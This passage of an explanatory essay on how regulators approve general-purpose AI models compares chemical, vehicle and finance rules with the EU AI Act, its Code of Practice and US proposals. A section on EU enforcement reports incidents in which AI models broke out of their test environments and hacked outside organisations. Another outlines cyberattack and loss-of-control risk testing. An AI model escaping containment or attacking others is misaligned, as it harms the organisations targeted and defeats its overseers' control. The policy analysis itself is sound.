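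A chatbot user can cross that line within one conversation. She might ask what an index fund is, mention £30,000 in a savings account, then ask which of two funds to buy. If the developer is not authorised, it is unclear whether the chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice, and she may have nobody to complain to. The High Livez fund's target market would exclude her if she needed the money within two years, but the chatbot can recommend the fund without having read the document.

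In January 2026 the FCA opened the Mills Review, which asked how AI could change retail financial services and how regulators might need to respond. Since April the FCA has also let authorised firms offer "targeted support". A firm defines a group of customers in similar circumstances, such as people with a lot of cash and no investments, and makes the same suggestion to everybody in the group. An authorised firm could offer this through a chatbot, but it would have to define the groups and suggestions first, so each piece of advice would have a target market.

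The FCA could treat specific recommendations from the general assistant as regulated advice, whatever the developer says the assistant is for. The developer would then have to become authorised or make the model refuse to give them. Refusal would be easier to justify here than in medicine, because choosing a fund is rarely urgent. But people who cannot afford an adviser would lose a source of advice, and some would turn to social media or a model running on their own computer.

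### Chemicals: registering uses and their conditions

Chemical suppliers often sell to other businesses that know much more than they do about how they will use the substance. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, uses this knowledge. Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes a year of a hazardous solvent for cleaning metal parts:

1. The supplier collects the identified uses, which are the uses it intends and any that its customers have told it about in writing.
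2. It registers the substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Above ten tonnes a year, it must also assess the risks.
3. For a hazardous substance like this one, it writes an exposure scenario for each use. This sets out the conditions that make the use safe, such as the amount, the length of a shift, the ventilation and the type of gloves.
4. It passes the scenarios to its customers with the safety data sheet, which also lists uses advised against.
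5. Each business customer, called a downstream user, compares its own use with the scenarios.

Exposure scenarios rest on a simple calculation:

risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ highest exposure considered safe

The ratio of exposure to the safe level has to be below 1. In an invented example, the safe level for a solvent is 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air. A worker beside a closed cleaning machine breathes air containing 20 milligrams per cubic metre, so the ratio is 0.2. A furniture restorer who sprays the solvent by hand in a small workshop breathes air containing 250, so the ratio is 2.5.

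The restorer can ask the supplier to assess spraying and add it to the identified uses, though the supplier may refuse on safety grounds. He can also change his methods to fit an existing scenario, or buy a different product. Otherwise he must generally assess the use himself and report it to ECHA. A business that uses less than one tonne a year doesn't have to write the full assessment, but it must still report the use and control the risk.

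A rule for AI models based on REACH could have the developer list uses together with the conditions under which they are safe. A developer might register summarising hospital notes, on condition that a clinician compares each summary with the original, and advise against using the model to decide, without supervision, which emergency patients to treat first. A hospital that wanted to do that anyway would have to run its own tests and report the use to a public body. The developer would not need to predict every use, and the regulator would learn about new ones from the companies that invented them. A related rule in the EU AI Act shifts duties to a company that gives an AI system a new high-risk purpose.

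McKernon and colleagues propose a less demanding model registry, in which developers would describe a model's functions and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Other companies could use only registered models. A description of functions would help, but without conditions of use, a deployer would have nothing to compare its service with.

REACH's approach to downstream users can be applied to AI deployers but not to everyone else. REACH does not count consumers as downstream users, so someone who uses paint stripper on a chair at home has no duty to assess anything. The law protects consumers mainly by making suppliers assess consumer uses and by restricting what they can sell to the public. A chat app has hundreds of millions of consumers, and its developer cannot leave out their uses.

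There is also no accepted equivalent of the risk ratio for AI models. A solvent evaporates in much the same way in different workshops, so a measurement in one is a fair guide to another. But a model's error rate can change when a deployer rewrites its instructions or connects a new tool. The developer could still state conditions of use, but would have much less reason than a solvent's manufacturer to believe they were sufficient.

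### The quality of the registrations

Under REACH, ECHA relies on companies' own files. It checks that a file is complete before giving the substance a registration number. By law, this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. The supplier can then sell the substance, and ECHA later examines only some files in depth.

Many of those files are inadequate. In 2018 ECHA did 286 detailed checks and found important safety information missing in 211 (74%). It picks files that look deficient or matter most, so the proportion among all registrations is probably lower. Still, the EU was worried enough to raise the minimum share of files that ECHA must check in each tonnage band from 5% to 20%.

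The missing information was mostly about the substances' hazards. If a supplier has the wrong safe level for a substance, its exposure scenarios will be wrong too, even if it describes protective measures such as gloves carefully. For a model, the equivalent would be a well-written list of uses based on poor tests. A regulator that checked only whether the developer had completed every field would miss the poor tests, much as the Australian templates let issuers produce well-presented determinations for badly matched funds.

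### Significant new uses

US chemical law can also stop a particular use before it begins. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a use of a chemical as a "significant new use" by rule. It must first consider the chemical's expected production volume and whether the use would change the kind of exposure people face or increase its size or duration. Anyone who wants to start that use must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance, and since 2016 they have also had to wait for the EPA to decide on the risk.

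In 2019, for example, the EPA issued a significant new use rule for asbestos products that had disappeared from the American market, including roofing felt and some floor tiles. No law had banned all of them, so a company could have started selling them again without seeking permission. The EPA can also define a significant new use by its conditions, such as using a chemical without certain protective equipment.

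This approach is closer to what a regulator of general-purpose models needs than a target market is. The regulator leaves ordinary uses, such as writing emails, alone and names a few that require a decision first. These might include letting a model control a water treatment plant without an operator, or prescribe medicines without a doctor. A company planning either one would have to notify the regulator and submit evidence about its own service.

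The method works only if the regulator acts before the use begins, because the EPA cannot call a use new if companies are already doing it. People have long been asking chatbots health questions, so that use would no longer count as new. New uses of a model also spread far faster than new uses of a solvent, because nobody has to build a factory or order materials. OpenAI's image generator had users on the day of its release. A 90-day notice period is reasonable for a company planning a project, but makes little sense for someone typing an unusual question.

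The regulator also has to anticipate the use. It could instead require notice of every use that the developer has not listed, as the EPA sometimes does for a single chemical. With a general-purpose model, companies would then send so many notices about harmless uses, such as writing wedding speeches, that the regulator would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

### Vehicle parts built on assumptions

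A supplier of electronic parts may have to design a component before any carmaker has ordered it. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, developers normally start with a particular vehicle system and work out how its failure could hurt people. For parts without a known vehicle, the standard allows a "safety element out of context", which means the supplier assumes a plausible context, documents it and designs for it.

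Take a sensor that measures how far the driver has pressed the brake pedal. The supplier goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assumes what the sensor will do and what the rest of the car will look like. For example, the car has a second pedal sensor, and its computer compares the two every 10 milliseconds.
2. It assumes safety requirements for the sensor and how strict they are, on a scale from A to D, where D is the strictest.
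3. It designs and tests the sensor against these requirements.
4. It gives the carmaker the test evidence and the list of assumptions, usually in a safety manual.
5. The carmaker checks every assumption against the real car.

If the car's computer compares the sensors only every 50 milliseconds, one of the assumptions is false. The carmaker can change the car, ask the supplier to change the sensor, or show by analysis that the slower check is still safe. It can't rely on the supplier's evidence without addressing the mismatch.

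A model developer could use the same method without naming a target market. It would state the conditions under which its test results hold, and the deployer would have to confirm them before release. For a hospital's medication checker, the list might include:

| Developer's assumption | What the hospital would check |
|---|---|
| The model sees every medicine the patient takes | Whether the records include medicines bought without a prescription |
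| A pharmacist reads each answer before anybody acts on it | How long pharmacists spend on an answer, and whether they catch deliberate errors |
| The model can read patient records but not change them | The permissions it has in the hospital's software |
| The model is the version that the developer tested | Whether the developer can update it without telling the hospital |

This is more useful than a general warning that answers may be wrong, because someone can check whether each item is true. It also divides the work sensibly between the developer, who knows the model, and the hospital, which knows its pharmacists.

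The FDA's discussion paper contains a rough version of this idea. According to Covington, a developer could voluntarily file a "master file" about its model with the agency, and a device maker could refer to it, with permission, in its own application. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device. The FDA also asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates to someone else's model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. A master file would come much closer to the vehicle standard if it had to include the assumptions behind the developer's tests.

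Little work seems to apply the full method to general-purpose models, though engineers have applied related safety methods to AI components with one job. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents a complete safety argument for a system that detects pedestrians and brakes automatically in a driving simulator. Although the permitted driving conditions were very simple, the argument took a research project involving universities and companies.

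The comparison with car parts also has a basic flaw. The sensor's supplier doesn't know the car, but it knows the sensor will measure a brake pedal, so it can list the ways the sensor might fail, such as sending no signal or the wrong one. The developer of a general-purpose model knows neither the setting nor the task. The developer can write down assumptions about the setting, but the deployer has to specify the task, so much of the safety analysis can't start until there is a deployer.

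Assumptions about people are particularly easy to get wrong. One is that if a model can answer a question correctly, a person using it will get the right answer too. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested this. Researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they liked, such as an internet search.

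Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, which was no better than the control group. An approver who had seen only the models' own scores would have badly overestimated what the public could do with them. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that a patient leaves out.

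In its own app, the developer fills both roles, like a supplier that also builds the car. It would have to write down its assumptions about users, then check them with trials before release and its own logs afterwards. A deployer that uses the API could check the assumptions for its own service, if the developer made this a condition of access. Nobody has to check them for downloaded weights. The safety manual can come with the download, but a hobbyist may never open it, and someone who steals the weights would mostly use it to learn which safeguards to remove.

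## How the EU AI Act regulates a model with no intended purpose

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law regulated AI by intended use, much as the EU regulates medical devices. The maker would state what its system was for, and the rules would depend on that purpose. A system for ranking job applicants would face strict rules, and a spam filter would face almost none. A system that could do both tasks did not fit well into this scheme.

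The two bodies that had to agree on the law dealt with this gap differently. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the Council, which represents the member states, kept intended purpose as the basis for regulation. A general-purpose system that people might put to a high-risk use would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk rules. Its developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. The developer would also have to act on any misuse it learned of.

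In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed regulating "foundation models" themselves, whatever people used them for. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models. Negotiators later replaced the term with "general-purpose AI", according to CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024).

The final EU AI Act, from 2024, regulates models and systems separately. Under *Recital 97*, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The duties attached to a system still depend mainly on its intended purpose, while those attached to a model depend on what it can do.

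### Purpose for systems, computing power for models

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. A system whose intended purpose is on the list is normally high-risk. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its materials about the system, including advertisements and technical documents.

The provider of a high-risk system must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, defined in Article 3(13), but such misuse does not make a system high-risk. For example, the maker of a CV-ranking tool must allow for recruiters who never look below the top ten names, while the maker of a general assistant has no such duty to consider recruiters who paste in CVs unless the assistant is itself high-risk.

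Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that, among other things, displays "significant generality", which CMS criticizes as circular. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concedes that a precise list of tasks is not feasible and uses a rough test instead. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

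A second threshold matters more. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that the most advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. For a model that uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every fragment of text, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments in the training data

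Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold of 10^25.

A developer can calculate the computing power needed for training before it starts. It cannot lower that figure by rewriting a document, whereas a bank can rewrite its description of a note's buyers. But computing power does not show who a model might harm or how, and the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The developer may therefore argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers equally powerful.

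### One model on its way to a recruiter

Suppose a developer trains the model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire cashiers.

The developer's first duty arises before the model is finished. Once it knows that training will pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks at most to notify the Commission. It then has two sets of duties, which the European Commission summarises in its guidance:

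| Article | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| 53, for all general-purpose models | Technical documents for the authorities; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content |
| 55, for models with systemic risk | Tests, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; protection against theft |

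Developers of free, open-source models escape some of the paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

Neither article requires the developer to say who the model is for. The information for other companies must include the model's intended tasks, but a description as broad as "writing and analysing text" would presumably be enough.

The software firm can be much more specific, because it knows that its customers are employers and that its tool ranks applicants. Under the Act, it is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must manage the risks, test accuracy, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The firm then assesses for itself whether the tool meets these requirements, because recruitment tools do not need a certificate from a notified body.

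The software firm relies on information from the developer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how an integrator uses the developer's documents for its own risk assessment and passes the relevant limits on to its customers. If those documents don't cover how the model treats a five-year career break, the firm has to find out itself.

The firm might also train the model further on past hiring decisions. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a model provider's duties only if this training uses more than a third of the original computing power, here 10^25 operations. Few firms would come close to that. A short round of extra training can still change how a model ranks people, and Teichmann suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour changes or whether the new use is high-risk. That test would be better but harder to apply. The threshold matters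 less in this example because the firm is already responsible for the finished tool.

As the deployer, the supermarket must follow the tool's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool.

The supermarket cannot avoid these duties by letting a manager make the final choice. Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidance that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The classification depends on whether the tool materially influences the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that tools which filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, while those that only detect duplicate CVs or schedule interviews may not be. Splitting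 a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts does not change its classification, because the assessment covers the combined system.

### When the supermarket uses a general assistant

Now suppose the supermarket never buys the tool. A manager pastes 300 CVs into a general chat assistant and asks for the best 20.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The manager may have done the last of these. If so, the supermarket would take on all the software firm's obligations without having its engineers or test results.

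In CEE Legal Matters, Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could become a provider without realising it. It is unclear whether one employee's misuse would be enough to make the company a provider. Management might first learn of the misuse when a rejected applicant uses data protection law to ask how the company made its decision. A company that fails to meet a provider's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

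All of this assumes that recruitment was outside the assistant's intended purpose. Otherwise, the assistant was already high-risk and its developer was the provider. Developers therefore have a strong reason to exclude recruitment in their terms of service, and some had started to add such restrictions by January 2025.

### What an exclusion achieves

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to limit this tactic. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For the 300 CVs, this gives roughly the following results:

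| What the developer publishes | Provider of the high-risk system | The supermarket's position |
|---|---|---|
| "For any office task", with no exclusions | The developer | Deployer |
| Terms that exclude recruitment, but a website that shows the assistant ranking applicants | The developer | Deployer |
| Terms, website and manuals that all exclude recruitment | Probably the supermarket | Provider, with all the duties |

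The applicants face the same ranking by the same model in all three cases.

When somebody else becomes the provider, Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying information and technical access. A consistent exclusion also removes this duty if it clearly states that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. The supermarket would then have to meet a provider's obligations without that cooperation, although the developer would still owe the general information that Article 53 requires for its model.

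DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks this may set a demanding standard for developers that advertise uses in recruitment or legal research. The presumption might not survive a legal challenge. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider intends, and the draft states that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Two paragraphs later, it states that high-risk uses will fall inside that purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A developer could argue that this erases the distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

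The draft's general principles also leave some practical questions open. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI bans CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. ChatGPT might then be high-risk for all its users or only for those clients. The second interpretation seems more sensible because those clients would in effect have a different product, but developers cannot yet be sure of it.

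The draft partly repeats the problem in finance of exclusions that exist only on paper. It would catch an AI developer that behaved like Firstmac, the lender that marketed a fund to the kind of people its own document excluded. But it would do so by comparing the developer's documents with each other, so a developer could state everywhere that its assistant is not for recruitment, see in its logs that thousands of people use it to rank applicants every day, and still seem to have a valid exclusion.

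The Council's 2022 version would have handled this better, because a developer's exclusion would not have counted if the developer had good reason to expect misuse. Under US medical device law, what a firm knows about its customers also matters. In EU finance, a distributor must report sales to people in the negative target market. The AI Act does not require the developer of an ordinary assistant to track how often people ignore its exclusions.

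Exclusions still do some good. CEE Legal Matters reports that experienced corporate buyers study the acceptable-use policy when they negotiate a licence. A supermarket with a legal department might see the exclusion and buy the tested recruitment tool instead, but a café owner hiring a waiter probably won't read the policy.

A ban on exclusions would require every general assistant to meet the high-risk rules for every listed use it could perform, from marking exams to assessing asylum applications. Developers would have to test their assistants for schools and border agencies they know nothing about, and might withdraw the products.

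A reasonable compromise would be to accept an exclusion only if the developer tries to enforce it, for example by making the assistant refuse to rank job applicants and checking a sample of conversations. A refusal would only slightly inconvenience an employer, who could use another tool or read the CVs.

### Scenarios in place of customers

The high-risk list covers little of what someone might do with a stolen model. Such misuse falls mainly under Article 55, whose duties are short and general. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way.

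For a model with systemic risk, the Code asks the developer to do roughly the following before release:

1. Write a framework that sets out how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.
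3. Describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.
4. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. Compare the results with acceptance criteria based on measurable levels of risk, usually defined by what the model can do.
6. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, or add safeguards and assess them again.
7. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, a model report with the results and the reasons for the decision.

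In one possible cyberattack scenario, a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a hospital's records. Testers could give novices the model and a copy of similar software, then count how many break in. The developer might have decided in advance that more than one success in 50 attempts (an invented figure) is unacceptable without further safeguards.

A scenario can replace a target market because it specifies what the tester should look for without listing the model's customers. It also includes victims who never use the product, such as a hospital's patients.

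The method covers far fewer everyday harms. The man's question about ibuprofen is not in any of the four compulsory categories or on the high-risk list. Unless the assistant counts as a medical device, which again depends on its intended purpose, neither set of rules automatically covers his question. The Code also requires developers to look for other risks, including risks to public health. A developer could decide that bad medical advice to millions of people is one of them, but it has considerable freedom to decide otherwise.

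The developer also writes its own acceptance criteria, much as an Australian issuer chooses its own review triggers. It could set the limit at one success in 50 attempts, or ten. The AI Office can challenge a weak limit, but the Code doesn't set a limit for all developers.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is stronger on who must act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer has to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people who hold these responsibilities must also have enough money, staff, information and computing power. Assigning responsibilities this way might have helped American Express, where product managers did not know who decided whether a bad figure called for a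 review.

The law requires documentation and notification, but the developer does not need permission to release a model. It approves its own product, as firms do in most of finance. The developer must send its model report by the time of release, though in some cases it can send an interim version first and the full report shortly afterwards. It can release the model without waiting for an answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, but the release goes ahead unless the Commission chooses to intervene.

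Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### The law in late 2026

The part of the Act that depends on intended purpose is not fully in force. High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

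The supermarket and the software firm therefore have another year before their duties as deployer and provider begin. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, already apply to them.

The rules for general-purpose models, which were missing from the 2021 proposal, have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

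So far, enforcement has consisted of requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. It has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations in incidents revealed in the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

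By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or January.

The AI Office has limited means to check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. ECHA's experience with chemical registrations supports their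 argument, since most of the files it examined closely lacked important safety information.

The investigations may also fail on a point of law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

There are at least two replies. People familiar with the investigations told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can fall under the Act without a public release. The Commission's guidance treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a service for others. Whether either reply works will probably depend on what the companies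 were using these models for at the time.

An exemption for research is much harder to defend when a model can attack other companies during a test, because the harm can occur before there is a release to approve. The exemption makes sense when the effects of a failed experiment stay in the laboratory.

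## Approving a model by what it can do or say: the United States and China

Officials in the United States and China can delay a general-purpose model without knowing who it is for. American officials look at how well the model can hack, while Chinese officials look at what it says about forbidden subjects. Both examine the model itself, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by rewriting its terms of service. But they learn only about the abilities or answers that somebody decided to test.

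### Proposals for a licence

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for treating the most capable models this way. They defined "frontier" models as highly capable ones that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Including models that only might be dangerous is important because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a rule that covered only models already known to be dangerous would often come too late.

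Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to make developers comply. Compliance could be enforced by requiring a licence to release a model, and possibly to develop one, or by giving an authority the power to find and punish violations. Depending on the results of a risk assessment, a developer would release the model freely, release it with safeguards or withhold it. These rules don't require a target market, but somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that their definition of the models to be covered was too imprecise for a regulation.

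*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure, borrowed mostly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission. It estimates how the model's abilities will progress, and the regulator checks its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
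3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. But an airliner has one job, and most of its requirements follow from having to take off, stay up and land. The second step is much harder for a model that both writes emails and finds software flaws, and *Certified Safe* names the list of requirements and the experiments to show they are met as two of its five main challenges.

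Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether drug approval would be a better model. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024) they found four places where it fits badly:

- The product is hard to define. Every pill in a batch is the same, but a model changes when somebody trains it further or connects a tool.
- Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to put probabilities on them. A drug trial at least starts with a disease and a list of likely side effects.
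- Harm can spread beyond the people who use the product.
- Several companies share the work of building and supplying it.

The first problem is the most serious for an approver, because the model they certify may have changed by the following week. The third seems to me as much a reason for approval as against it, because harm that spreads is hard to undo after release.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval. They thought better tests and experience with milder AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

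Support for licensing then faded. OpenAI had argued for licences for powerful models, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US government came to see regulation as a threat to AI development. The remaining agreement was on developers writing and publishing their own safety frameworks.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the government measures a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and can designate it a covered frontier model. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

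A model's measured ability depends on how it is tested. Suppose the benchmark had 100 break-in tasks, and a model succeeded at each of them in 20% of its attempts. With one attempt per task, it would score about 20. With ten, it would score about 89, since the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The model would therefore exceed a threshold of 50 only if it were given more than one attempt. The standard has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time, and because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether those choices are sensible.

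The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics think such a requirement now exists in practice, as the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but declined to publish it.

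The export controls don't technically contradict the order, because the denial covers only one section of it and the government's power over exports comes from elsewhere. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its product will probably not treat the next request as optional.

The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both sources give one critic's views, though he says experts across the political spectrum have described the system in the same way.

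"Licensing" may be too generous a term for the present arrangement, because AI developers are not assured of a known standard, a decision or a right to appeal against a refusal, as licence applicants normally are. On the other hand, the government has used its strongest power against one company, over models whose abilities had alarmed many people, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

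### Three bills in Congress

Congress now has three serious proposals, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

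They differ in who tests, against what, and what it takes to stop a release. The entries marked with an asterisk come from Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), which describes the July version:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations, which the regulator licenses* |
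| Standard | The regulator's evaluation regime | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standard; developers follow their own frameworks, which must meet minimum requirements* |
| Who can block release | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk* |

Suppose a developer has finished a model that may be able to break into hospital networks, and the regulator is too short-staffed to review it. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer can't release the model without approval, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it can unless somebody acts to stop it. American drug law has used both systems. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't refuse it within 60 days. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the FDA's approval.

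If the regulator is slow, a rule that requires its approval is safer, but it also holds back harmless models, so a lot depends on the regulator's staff. Commenting on a proposal for tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with new releases. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, the government could test faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, at least while there are so few companies.

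The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, so it would cover a model that attacks somebody during development, a case where the EU's research exemption is a problem. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Their main complaint is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would take 18 months to start.

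The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years had to hire a verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could suspend the model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days after a written finding.

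Harm counted as "catastrophic" only if a single incident involving certain weapons, crimes or a loss of control caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Harm from an assistant telling 50 parents the wrong dose of paracetamol in separate conversations would not qualify.

The verifier would also have had to assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hacking score may help estimate the risk, but the benefits depend on who uses the model and for what, which is the question capability tests were supposed to avoid. Developers would have had to publish a model's intended uses in a transparency report, but the summary doesn't link that list to the verifier's decision.

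The bills' treatment of state laws has also changed. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. That month the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in a letter asking senators for binding government standards that states can exceed. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

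### China's filing system

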